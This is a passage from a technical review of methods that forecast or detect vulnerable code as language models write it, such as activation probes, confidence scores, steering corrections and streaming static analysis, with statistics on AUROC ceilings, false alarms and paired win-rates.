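A model's output probabilities offer another way to predict errors. If the model gave each token it wrote a high probability, it was confident in that wording, and software can compute this without any training. *Detection Without Correction* compared this measure with probes on 500 trivia questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, confidence detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe with 0.671. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores were 0.761 and 0.660. (The paper's abstract gives a larger gap for Pythia, 0.157, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

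The comparison favored the probes because it used the best of five positions, four of which came after the model had started its answer. At the end of the prompt, the Qwen probe scored only 0.630.

But confidence isn't available until the model has written something. Before that point, the alternatives to a probe are predicting from the text of the prompt and asking the model how likely it is to be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether answers would be correct better than both the models' stated confidence and baselines that don't use activations. This is compatible with the other study, because neither comparison used the probabilities of a finished answer.

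Confidence may also work less well for security than for trivia. A trivia answer is a few words long, and a model that lacks the fact often spreads its probability over several candidates. A vulnerable function can contain forty lines of routine code and one bad choice, so averaging confidence over all its tokens would hide low confidence in that choice. The bad choice may also have a high probability, as can happen with a database query built by joining strings if the training data contained thousands like it. Still, confidence takes almost no computation, so any test of a probe on finished code should include it for comparison.

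### The ceiling that sampling sets

When a model picks its words partly at random, even a perfect forecast from the prompt alone will be wrong on some runs. Suppose half of all prompts produce vulnerable code in 30% of runs and the other half in 70%. A perfect forecaster gives every run a score equal to its prompt's rate, either 0.3 or 0.7.

To get the AUROC, pick one vulnerable run and one secure run at random. The vulnerable run comes from a riskier prompt with probability 0.7, and the secure run comes from a safer prompt with probability 0.7. There are three possible results:

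- The vulnerable run has the higher score with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- The secure run has the higher score with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- The scores are equal with probability 0.42, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

The AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. No amount of training data and no better classifier can raise it.

For a large set of equally common prompts with vulnerability rates $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the highest possible AUROC is

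$$A_{\max} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j p_i\,(1-p_j)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i \,\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i > p_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If every prompt has the same rate, the ceiling is 0.5, whatever that rate is. If half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half a rate of 90%, it is 0.90. A more realistic mix might have 90% of prompts at a rate of 2% and the rest at 60%, which gives 0.86. The ceiling is high when prompts differ a lot in risk, as Rahman and colleagues' finding that insecurity depends mostly on the task suggests they do.

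This ceiling does not explain the 0.70 average that Sternfeld and colleagues found, because their models always picked the most likely next token. Each prompt therefore had practically one outcome, and a perfect forecaster would have scored close to 1. The last token's activations may lack the necessary information, or the probes may have been too simple or trained on too few examples to extract it. In a separate experiment with random sampling, typos affected a similar number of CWEs, but all the probe results come from the runs without sampling.

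Anyone testing a probe on sampled runs should therefore estimate the ceiling from repeated runs and report it next to the AUROC. Alternatively, they can compare the probe's scores with each prompt's measured rate, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for competition mathematics. They found rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.64, where 1 means the same order. Some of the disagreement is due to noise in the measured rates. The ceiling also applied when He and Jiralerspong predicted unwanted behaviour in sampled answers, because each of their forecasts gave all four answers to a prompt the same probability. A reference probe that read the answers could score each one separately.

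### A plan or cues in the prompt

An accurate forecast does not show what the probe has detected. The activations may already encode the choice to concatenate strings, or they may only reflect cues in the prompt that tend to precede concatenation. A monitor can work with cues alone, but then a classifier that reads the prompt might do as well without access to the activations.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define a plan strictly. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that both causes it to appear and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" has a feature for that word that makes it write "an" instead of "a". They found such features in Qwen3 models, more clearly in the larger ones (up to 14 billion parameters). But even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing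 rhyming couplets.

A probe can succeed even when the model has no such plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models write the second line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes on the line break before it. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, the probes could predict the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a different couplet. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the new line followed the other couplet's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the Qwen and Llama models, the replacement had almost no effect, because when these models needed the rhyme, they went back to the rhyme word in the first line instead of using the information at the line break.

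The same could happen with code. A probe on the last token of the customer-lookup prompt might detect that the request involves a database and user input, while the model works out how to build the query only when it reaches that point, by attending back to the request. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Whether code is vulnerable may be easier to forecast than a single token because it is a broader property, but the flaw often appears much more than eight tokens after the prompt.

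November 2026 results from He and Jiralerspong suggest that much of a forecast can come from the prompt's content. They predicted the average activations of answers by Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.5's own activations from the prompt explained 86% of the variation between prompts, and activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, for the same prompts explained 81%. For answers by Gemma 4, which comes from a different company, the corresponding figures were 85% and 82%.

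Qwen2.5 cannot access any plan that Gemma 4 has formed, so most of this information must be available to any capable model given the prompt. However, an average over a whole answer mostly reflects its topic, and the choice between two ways of writing a query would barely change that average. The missing few percent could include the choices that matter for security.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, shows how easily a probe for plans can give a misleading result. Sion gave Gemma 4 written descriptions of small mazes with two starting moves and trained a probe to detect where the path the model did not choose would have led. The original target was the end of that path, but before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 mazes and found that this end point always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have found it by picking out the lowest reward, even if the model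 had no plan.

Sion changed the target to a point partway along the path and required the probe to be right in both mazes of a matched pair. The probe did this in 2.0% of 293 pairs, about what guessing would give. A classifier that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. In a later experiment, which kept the chosen move and certain other clues the same in both mazes, decoding was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no plan, since the probe may have missed one. For code, the equivalent precaution is to check how well the text alone predicts the label before concluding that the activations add information.

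*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful test to separate the two explanations. It compares two probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, one using that model's activations and the other using a different model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of the questions, so a probe that detects when one model will fail also detects when the others will.

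They then scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted better than the other model's, closing about 5% of the gap between the AUROC from the other model's activations and a perfect score. On mathematics, a model's own activations still gave no advantage. So the activations contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but it accounts for only a small part of the probes' performance.

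Ashuach and colleagues name coding as an area for future work. Sternfeld and colleagues' setup would suit it well because three models wrote code for the same tasks. One could take the prompts where only one of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code, and test whether Qwen3-Coder's activations predict its own flaws better than DeepSeek-Coder's activations do.

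## Detecting trouble while the code is being written

A probe can score each token the model writes after the prompt. Suppose a model joins strings to build the query in 30% of its runs on the customer lookup. The best possible score at the end of the prompt is 0.3, and it may stay near there while the model writes the function's name and opens the database connection. Then the model reaches `name = ` and writes either `'" + name` or `?`. After that, the best score is close to 1 in the runs that join strings and close to 0 in the rest. Random sampling no longer limits the forecast because the probe can detect which option was sampled.

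By then, however, the flaw is in the code. A system can still stop the run or ask for a rewrite before anyone uses the function, but waiting for more evidence always leaves less time to act. The best time for an alarm is slightly earlier, when the activations already indicate that the model will write a joined string but the text doesn't yet contain one.

De Negri and colleagues measure this timing by marking the token where a failure begins and recording how far before or after it the first alarm comes. For repetition loops, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began in Apertus and Llama 3.1, but after it had begun in Mistral 7B. They also compare each probe with an alarm that flags tokens at random, because when loops start late in a response, even a random alarm will often precede them.

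Lead times could differ greatly between types of vulnerability. An SQL injection often starts at one recognisable token, but a missing permission check becomes definite only when the model writes the sensitive operation without it, because until then the model could still add the check.

### Mixture of Corrections

In July 2025, Yu and colleagues described a system that looks for flaws at every token and tries to prevent them. It is called Mixture of Corrections, and it works like this:

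1. Run the vulnerable and repaired functions from SVEN through the model and store the activation vector at the last token of each.
2. Train a separate linear probe for each of the nine CWEs, using about 50 to 150 functions per probe.
3. For each CWE, compute a correction, which is a vector pointing from vulnerable code towards secure code. The simplest version is a difference of means, secure minus vulnerable.
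4. While the model writes new code, apply all nine probes to the activation vector at each token.
5. If a probe classifies the vector as vulnerable, add the correction for that CWE. If several probes fire, add all their corrections.

In symbols, the last step is

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha(t) \sum_{j \in F_t} \Delta_j$$

where $F_t$ is the set of CWEs whose probes fire at token $t$ and $\Delta_j$ is the correction for CWE $j$. The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks exponentially as the output gets longer. Without it, the effects of many corrections build up and can make the text less meaningful.

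On finished functions, the probes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were right 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the model itself when asked whether the code was vulnerable. That gap is too large to be luck, although the test set appears to be small. The accuracy for each CWE is a multiple of ten percentage points, and the F1 scores fit a test set of five vulnerable and five secure functions per CWE. With 90 functions in total, the standard error of the 79% would be about 4 points.

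The 79% accuracy also depended on the prompt, in which Yu and colleagues placed examples of vulnerable and secure code before each function. Without these examples, accuracy fell to 68%. Ordinary coding requests don't include them, so 68% may be closer to the probes' accuracy in practice.

To test the whole system, Yu and colleagues had CodeQL judge the security of generated code and measured function on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They tried four ways of computing the corrections. The most secure version used a small neural network to compute them and raised the share of secure outputs from 76.8% to 85.7%. For a version that takes the correction from the probe's own weights, they also removed parts of the system one at a time:

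| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Secure outputs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Correction at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Correction only when a probe fires | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Only when a probe fires, without the shrinking factor | 85.8% | 69.6% |

Using the probes to choose when to intervene raised both scores. This is the best evidence that the probes detect something useful during generation, but it is indirect. Each probe was trained on the vector at the last token of a complete function, which can reflect all the code. During generation, the same probe must classify vectors from the middle of a line, such as the one just after `cursor.`, when most of the function may not exist yet. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the probes' accuracy on unfinished code. Intervening less often could also explain part of the improvement, since large changes to the activations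 damage the output. A good control would be to make the same number of corrections at randomly chosen tokens.

Yu and colleagues also reversed the corrections to make the code less secure. Two of the four versions lowered the share of secure outputs on the 7B model by about 1 point, but the other two raised it, to 78.9% and 80.4%. The researchers suggest that the nine vectors partly cancel out because the reversed test adds all of them at every token. If so, we can't learn much about each vector from the test. But the result still makes it unclear how much of the 8.9-point gain comes from the direction of the corrections and how much from disturbing the model in general.

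The gains were also much smaller on other models. The best version raised the share of secure outputs from 83.8% to 85.0% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 87.8% to 88.5% on the 14-billion-parameter one. Security and function were measured on different benchmarks, as in the early evaluations of SafeCoder, so a correction that broke database code would not lower the HumanEval score.

### A direction for secure code

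Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for a single direction that represents code security in general. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of a snippet, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which it would choose. They then appended each answer separately and subtracted the activations for the insecure choice from those for the secure one. Averaging these differences over pairs gave a difference-of-means direction. The secure version was (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter cancelled out in the average. The direction changed little after about 50 pairs.

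To see what happens as code appears, they calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation vector at each token. Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). In their example, a secure password-hashing function contained the three most positive tokens, and a version that used the broken MD5 algorithm contained strongly negative ones.

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of a flaw while writing it. This is a strong reading of the evidence, because a negative score around `md5` might only mean that the model associates the name with insecure code. A simple search for the name would also catch such code. The researchers propose but did not build a real-time detector that would raise an alarm when the score drops below a threshold, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

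The activations also distinguish types of flaw to some extent. A linear classifier for four groups of flaws, including unsafe use of `eval()` and poor input validation, reached an F1 of 0.72 at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. However, it used activations from finished insecure snippets, and flaws of the same type tend to share vocabulary, so a classifier using only the text might do as well.

They did test whether the direction can change what a model writes. They added it to the activations at every token, including those of the prompt, with no probe to decide when. On CWEval, the improvements were modest:

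| Model | Working and secure, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 19.0% | 20.1% |

Random directions of the same length gave no improvement in a separate test on Llama 3.1, so the security direction does more than disturb the model. Subtracting the security direction made DeepSeek's and Mistral's code clearly worse on a second benchmark, as expected, but made no clear difference for Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama.

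### Scores along a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens that a monitor can read before the final code appears. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe scores along reasoning traces in seven models. They used the scores to predict whether the final response would be harmful and whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong, but they did not test code.

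Scores from single tokens were too unstable to use. They changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so whether such a score crossed a threshold depended heavily on which token the probe happened to read. Pooling solved this. The researchers first passed each activation vector through a small trained network, and then kept the highest value that each entry had reached so far:

$$m_{t,j} = \max_{i \le t} z_{i,j}$$

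Here $z_{i,j}$ is entry $j$ of the transformed vector at token $i$, and the probe computes its score at token $t$ from the vector $m_t$. For harmful responses, pooled probes (mean or maximum) had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.720 for probes that used only the last token. Language models given the reasoning as text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

A running maximum could cause trouble with code, because models often draft a function and then rewrite it to fix a mistake. The joined string in an abandoned draft would stay in the maximum even after the model had replaced it with a placeholder, although the score could still fall if other entries with negative weights rose.

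Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested whether training a probe requires the model's own responses, which take a lot of work to generate and label. They used a template to ask the model whether ready-made examples were harmful, and trained the probe with the labels that came with the examples. They report that this works almost as well. For the five Qwen and Llama models, max-pooled probes trained this way lost about 1 point of AUROC on average (0.954 against 0.965), but for the two Gemma 4 models they lost 10 and 12 points. With mean pooling, Gemma probes trained on templates did about as well as those trained on the models' own responses.

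Templates may be less suitable for predicting vulnerable code than harmful text. Harmful text looks similar whoever wrote it, so a general concept of harm helps a lot in predicting it, but predicting vulnerable code requires capturing the mistakes a particular model makes.

The mathematics results are probably a better guide to accidental flaws, because a wrong answer is also a mistake. They were much weaker, with max-pooled probes scoring between 0.66 and 0.76 on the MATH benchmark and between 0.31 and 0.76 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. On mathematics problems, classifiers that used the shape of the whole score curve, such as its trend and fluctuations, were almost as accurate after 5% of the reasoning as at the end, whereas for harmful responses accuracy kept improving throughout the reasoning. If security flaws follow the pattern of mathematical errors, reading thousands of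 extra reasoning tokens may add little until the model starts to write code.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor that could point to the failing step would let a system go back to just before it and continue from there. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models. They split each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens, had the model continue several times from various points, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the chance of success from step $t$, the failing step is the first one for which

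$$\max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1$$

The failing step is the one after which the solution never again has more than a 10% chance of success. For example, if the model drops a minus sign and builds everything else on the mistake, the failing step is the one where it dropped the sign.

They then trained a probe to identify this step from the activations of the complete solution. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's choice was within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time. A rule that ignores the activations and always picks the same fraction of the solution's length was that close 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training set-ups. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a different kind of probe scored 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

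The length rule does well because failing steps tend to come late, typically 70–75% of the way through. Noise in the labels may also hide some of what the probes detect, since each estimate of $V_t$ came from only 4 to 16 continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main limitation. Live monitoring would also be difficult because whether a solution can recover depends partly on what the model writes next.

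The same activations were more useful for predicting whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using simple features of the text. So a probe can help predict whether a run will fail without helping to find where it goes wrong.

Locating the flaw should be easier in code, where the vulnerable line can often be identified once it is written. In *SPLASH*, Rahman and colleagues compare the probability an auditing model assigns to each statement during a security review with the probability it assigns during a style review. Ranking statements by this comparison puts the vulnerable one first in 58% of insecure programs. The method works on finished code and doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote it. A probe meant to locate flaws during generation should at least beat a simple rule such as picking the line with the database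 call.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If each token of a harmless run has a probability $r$ of raising a false alarm, and errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - r)^T$$

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would raise at least one false alarm in 2% of 200-token functions, 39% of 5,000-token runs and 86% of 20,000-token runs. To keep false alarms to 1% of 5,000-token runs, it could raise only about one per 500,000 tokens.

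Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. If false alarms came in bursts of ten tokens, the same rate of 0.01% per token would affect only about 5% of harmless 5,000-token runs. The error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to how many runs a monitor will interrupt, and the threshold has to be set using complete runs. De Negri and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of healthy responses, such as 5%, raise any alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also sets its thresholds on whole traces, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. A threshold chosen this way gives the intended false alarm rate only on runs of similar length.

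Running several probes at once makes false alarms more common. Suppose each of the nine probes in Mixture of Corrections wrongly fired on 20% of secure tokens, consistent with an accuracy of about 80%. If their errors were independent, at least one would fire on 87% of secure tokens. A small nudge to the activations may do little harm when it isn't needed, but stopping the run that often would make the model unusable.

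*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) checks less often, waiting until a function is complete before running it through a language model with information about the surrounding project. A probe on that model's activations scores the function in about one second, fast enough to keep up with a coding agent. On real C and C++ functions, the system was right 60.0% of the time and flagged 40% of the secure functions. If the errors were independent, a set of five secure functions would have a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Lbath and Amini plan to send flagged functions to a slower, more thorough detector, which is a more realistic use than interrupting the developer.

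### Static analysis on streaming code

Once a model has written part of its code, a monitor can inspect the text instead of the activations. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with reasoning models, which often draft code in their reasoning long before they deliver it. In six such models, 52% to almost 100% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in the reasoning. After completing the draft closest to the delivered code, the models wrote another 203 to 6,028 tokens of reasoning on average, which leaves time to fix a mistake.

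SecReason parses the draft as the model writes it and applies Semgrep rules to each completed statement. Some rules need more context, so the analyser waits until the function or code block is complete. To detect SQL injection, for example, it has to trace the user's input to the query. When a rule matches, the system pauses the model and inserts a warning into its reasoning that identifies the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a fix. The model then continues from there. Scanning took 0.9% of the generation time on average.

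SecReason flagged 323 of 324 insecure runs, using rules that a language model had written from examples of the same 173 tasks. At the first alarm, a median of 54% to 82% of the output was still to come, depending on the model. When Han and colleagues wrote rules from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules caught only 7.0% of the insecure runs. Semgrep's official rules caught 36.7%, and 40% of their warnings were false. The results with the first set of rules therefore show how early an alarm can come if a suitable rule exists, but they are weak evidence of how many flaws the system would catch on new tasks.

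The repair results depend on the rules in the same way. Han and colleagues selected tasks on which Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4 sometimes wrote vulnerable code. With the custom rules, the share of runs that produced working, secure code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. With the official rules, it rose from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma.

Han and colleagues also tried sending the same warning after the response was complete. This produced working, secure code almost as often as the early warning did (at most six percentage points less), but used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. For code that nobody runs until it is finished, the main benefit of an early alarm is therefore that it saves tokens.

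Early warnings also did less damage when they were wrong. The researchers deliberately added rules that flagged harmless code. False warnings during the reasoning raised the share of broken programs by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 11 points for false warnings after the response. In a sample of runs with false warnings during the reasoning, the model explicitly rejected the warning 45% of the time. A monitor with many false alarms may therefore still be useful if they only prompt the model to recheck the code.

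For SQL injection, a streaming analyser is a hard baseline to beat. It needs no labelled runs or access to activations, and it can show the developer the exact line. A probe is more useful for flaws that no rule covers, and it could trigger the same kind of warning. But much of the warnings' effect came from their detail. When Han and colleagues left out the suggested fix, the share of working, secure code fell by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, even though the warning still named the flaw and quoted the code. With a probe trained on one CWE, the warning can name the flaw and include some standard advice, but another tool would have to find the line.

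## Whether the classifier recognises vulnerability or only compares versions

A probe that raises an alarm during a run has to classify a single piece of code without another version to compare it to. Researchers often test probes on pairs instead, such as SVEN's functions before and after a security fix. They usually measure the *paired win-rate*, the share of pairs in which the probe scores the vulnerable version above the fixed one.

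A probe can have a perfect win-rate and still be poor at flagging vulnerable code. Suppose it scores the vulnerable customer lookup 0.4 and its repair 0.3, and a vulnerable file-upload function 0.8 and its repair 0.7. Both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates vulnerable code from secure code, because the repaired upload function scores well above the vulnerable lookup. In a live run there is only one version, so its score can't be compared with a repair's.

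### High win-rates and weak detection

Melo, Catarino and colleagues measured both abilities on the same activations in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (October 2026). Some of them had earlier trained the feature-based classifiers for Java bugs. This time they ran existing C code through eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. The code came from three sets of vulnerable functions paired with their repairs: 1,618 pairs from DeltaSecommits, 423 from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs.

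They ordered the pairs by computing a difference-of-means direction from the training pairs and checking which version of each held-out pair lay further along it. The win-rate was 87–88% from layer 3 to layer 23 and fell to 70% at layer 27. The three datasets gave similar results. The win-rate for each group of models averaged between 83% and 86% over layers 3 to 23.

Melo and colleagues classified single functions with a logistic regression trained on activations averaged over all tokens, and its AUROC peaked at 0.648. A small neural network with 64 hidden units did no better, at 0.635 to 0.644. Yu and colleagues also gained nothing from a small network on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where its accuracy was 77%, compared with 79% for the linear probe. Larger networks or learned pooling might still extract more information, a possibility Melo and colleagues leave open.

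The same activations contained a lot of information about the kind of code. When Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell vulnerable functions of one CWE from those of another, the median AUROC was 0.877. Only closely related memory errors were hard to tell apart (0.58 to 0.72). Distinguishing CWEs is much easier than detecting a flaw, since code that opens files looks different from code that copies memory whether or not either is flawed. The result still suggests why single functions are hard to classify. If a probe's score depends mostly on what the code does, a flaw may change the score too little to be detected.

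### How both figures can hold

A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the score of a piece of code is

$$s = c + \delta v + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a level that both versions of a function share, $v$ is 1 for the vulnerable version and 0 for the repaired one, $\delta$ is the amount a vulnerability adds, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that differs between versions. Let $c$ and $\varepsilon$ follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

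When we compare a function with its own repair, $c$ cancels out. When we compare two unrelated functions, it doesn't. This gives

$$\text{win-rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A win-rate of 87.5% requires the first fraction to be 1.150, and an AUROC of 0.648 requires the second to be 0.380. Dividing the second by the first and squaring the result gives the noise's share of the variance:

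$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \left(\frac{0.380}{1.150}\right)^2 \approx 0.11$$

So among functions with the same label, about 89% of the variance in the score comes from differences between the functions' code, and the rest comes from noise. Measured in standard deviations of that noise, a vulnerability adds 1.63 to the score, but the baseline scores of two unrelated functions typically differ by about 3.2.

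An alarm with a fixed threshold would work badly on such scores. With the threshold halfway between the two class averages, it would flag 61% of vulnerable functions and 39% of secure ones. It would treat both versions of a function the same way in about three quarters of pairs, even though 87.5% of pairs are ranked correctly. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 5% of secure functions, it would catch about 13% of vulnerable ones.

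These numbers are only illustrative, because the win-rate comes from a difference of means on the raw activations, while the AUROC comes from a logistic regression on a compressed version of them. The numbers also depend on the assumption that every vulnerability adds the same amount, which is surely false.

AUROC barely reflects how well a classifier orders pairs. With 1,618 pairs, there are about 2.6 million ways to match a vulnerable function with a secure one, and only 1,618 of them match a function with its own repair. A classifier can therefore also have a high AUROC but order pairs poorly. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's certainty predict correct answers to reasoning problems. One measure had an overall AUROC of 0.799, but it correctly ranked right and wrong answers to the same question only 58% of the time, because it mostly separated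 easy questions from hard ones.

A forecasting probe can similarly get a good AUROC by recognising risky tasks. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that studies rarely control for problem difficulty when they predict reasoning outcomes from activations. Studies with several runs per prompt should separately report how well the probe distinguishes between runs of the same prompt.

### Vulnerable code or unpatched code

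Melo and colleagues warn that their direction may partly encode whether code comes from before or after a change. In every one of their pairs, the vulnerable version is the older one. Newer versions may also differ consistently in other ways, such as having more checks or handling more special cases, and a direction that responds to those differences would order the pairs just as well.

One test would be to apply the direction to harmless changes, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. If the direction also separated the old code from the new, it would be detecting the change itself. Melo and colleagues didn't run this test because they lacked data. The C++ refactoring dataset they cite has only 16 examples.

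In their tests, a direction computed from memory-safety pairs put 84% of information-disclosure pairs and 80% of resource-leak pairs in the right order. The models may represent vulnerability in general, or many repairs may add similar-looking checks. Transfer involving injection flaws was weaker, at 70–75%, which fits the second explanation slightly better, because repairing an injection flaw often means rewriting a query or command, as in the customer lookup, without adding a check.

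The classifier could also be using length, since the vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average. When Melo and colleagues removed the part of each activation that code length could predict and retrained the single-function probes, the peak AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models. They say the direction also persists after a similar correction. But the model-by-model figures are for single functions, and length could help much more in ranking the two versions in a pair, because they are otherwise almost identical.

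Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested both worries on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They trained a probe on each of 67 models and compared it with a classifier that uses only the words and symbols in the code. In their data the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable beats every probe. They therefore looked at two subsets:

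| Pairs | Probe win-rate | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| 564 pairs with less than 5% difference in length | 78% (median) | 64% |
| 125 pairs where the repair removed code | 55% (median) | 45% |

On the pairs of similar length, the probes clearly used something besides length and vocabulary. But where the repair removed code, they did little better than guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on code that repairs add. They trained the probes on all the pairs, so the probes could have learned to rely on added code, and training only on pairs of similar length might weaken that reliance.

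This matters for forecasting because code that a model has just written has no earlier version. A secure customer lookup uses a placeholder and is about as long as the vulnerable one, so a probe that had learned to detect traces of a patch could score the two almost the same.

### Functions that cannot be classified alone

Probes may do poorly on single functions partly because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the surrounding code. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* gives the example of a function from Google's TensorFlow Lite that splits an array into equal parts and divides by the number of parts. It crashes if that number is zero, so it is vulnerable only if some caller can pass zero. A probe given only the function could not classify such cases reliably, however good the activations are.

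Comparing two versions avoids much of this problem. A version that rejects zero is at least as safe as one that doesn't, whoever calls it. So the win-rates may be high and the AUROC low partly because there is often no answer to whether a single version is vulnerable, even when one version is safer than the other.

If so, how well the probe can work depends on the type of flaw. For the division by zero, replacing the yes-or-no label with a conditional one, such as "vulnerable if a caller can pass zero", would help. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes this approach with written explanations. SQL injection in a generated function is usually less ambiguous, because the request often makes clear that the name comes from a user, and a security test can then determine the label.

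### Flaws of a type the probe has never seen

A probe that had learned to recognise vulnerability in general should also work on types of flaw missing from its training data. Wiryadi tested this with code review in mind. The most widely used coding agents don't expose their activations, but a company could have an open model review an agent's code and attach a probe to the reviewer. The probe would have access to the reviewer's activations as it reads the finished code, but not to those of the model that wrote it.

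Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five open models, using SVEN's Python functions for four weakness types (CWEs): path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 234 Python vulnerabilities from PatchEval, a collection of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and their fixes. None of the 234 was labelled with a training CWE. The cleanest comparison comes from the 147 whose fix changed a single function.

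The table shows paired win-rates. For the chain-of-thought column, Wiryadi asked the same model to reason step by step about whether the function was vulnerable, then used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

| Model | Probe, 147 unseen | Chain of thought, 147 unseen | Probe, all 234 unseen | Probe, 169 of the trained types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 61.2% | 57.8% | 66.4% | 75.9% |
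| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.2% | 55.5% | 69.4% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 60.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.4% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.3% |

Every probe beat chance on unseen types, so at least part of what it learned applies to them. The last two columns show how much each probe's score drops when the type is new. The probes for the two Qwen models lose about 10 points. The other three lose 3 points or less, but they weren't very good on the trained types either.

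The probe's advantage over chain-of-thought prompting is less certain. Its win-rate was higher for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, whose prompted answers were worse than guessing. With 147 pairs, each win-rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test would often miss a real difference of 5 or 10 points. The probe's advantage over prompts without step-by-step reasoning was clearer. It was significant for three models when the prompt had no examples and for four when it had a few. The probe also needs only one pass over the code, whereas chain-of-thought prompting requires the model to write out its reasoning.

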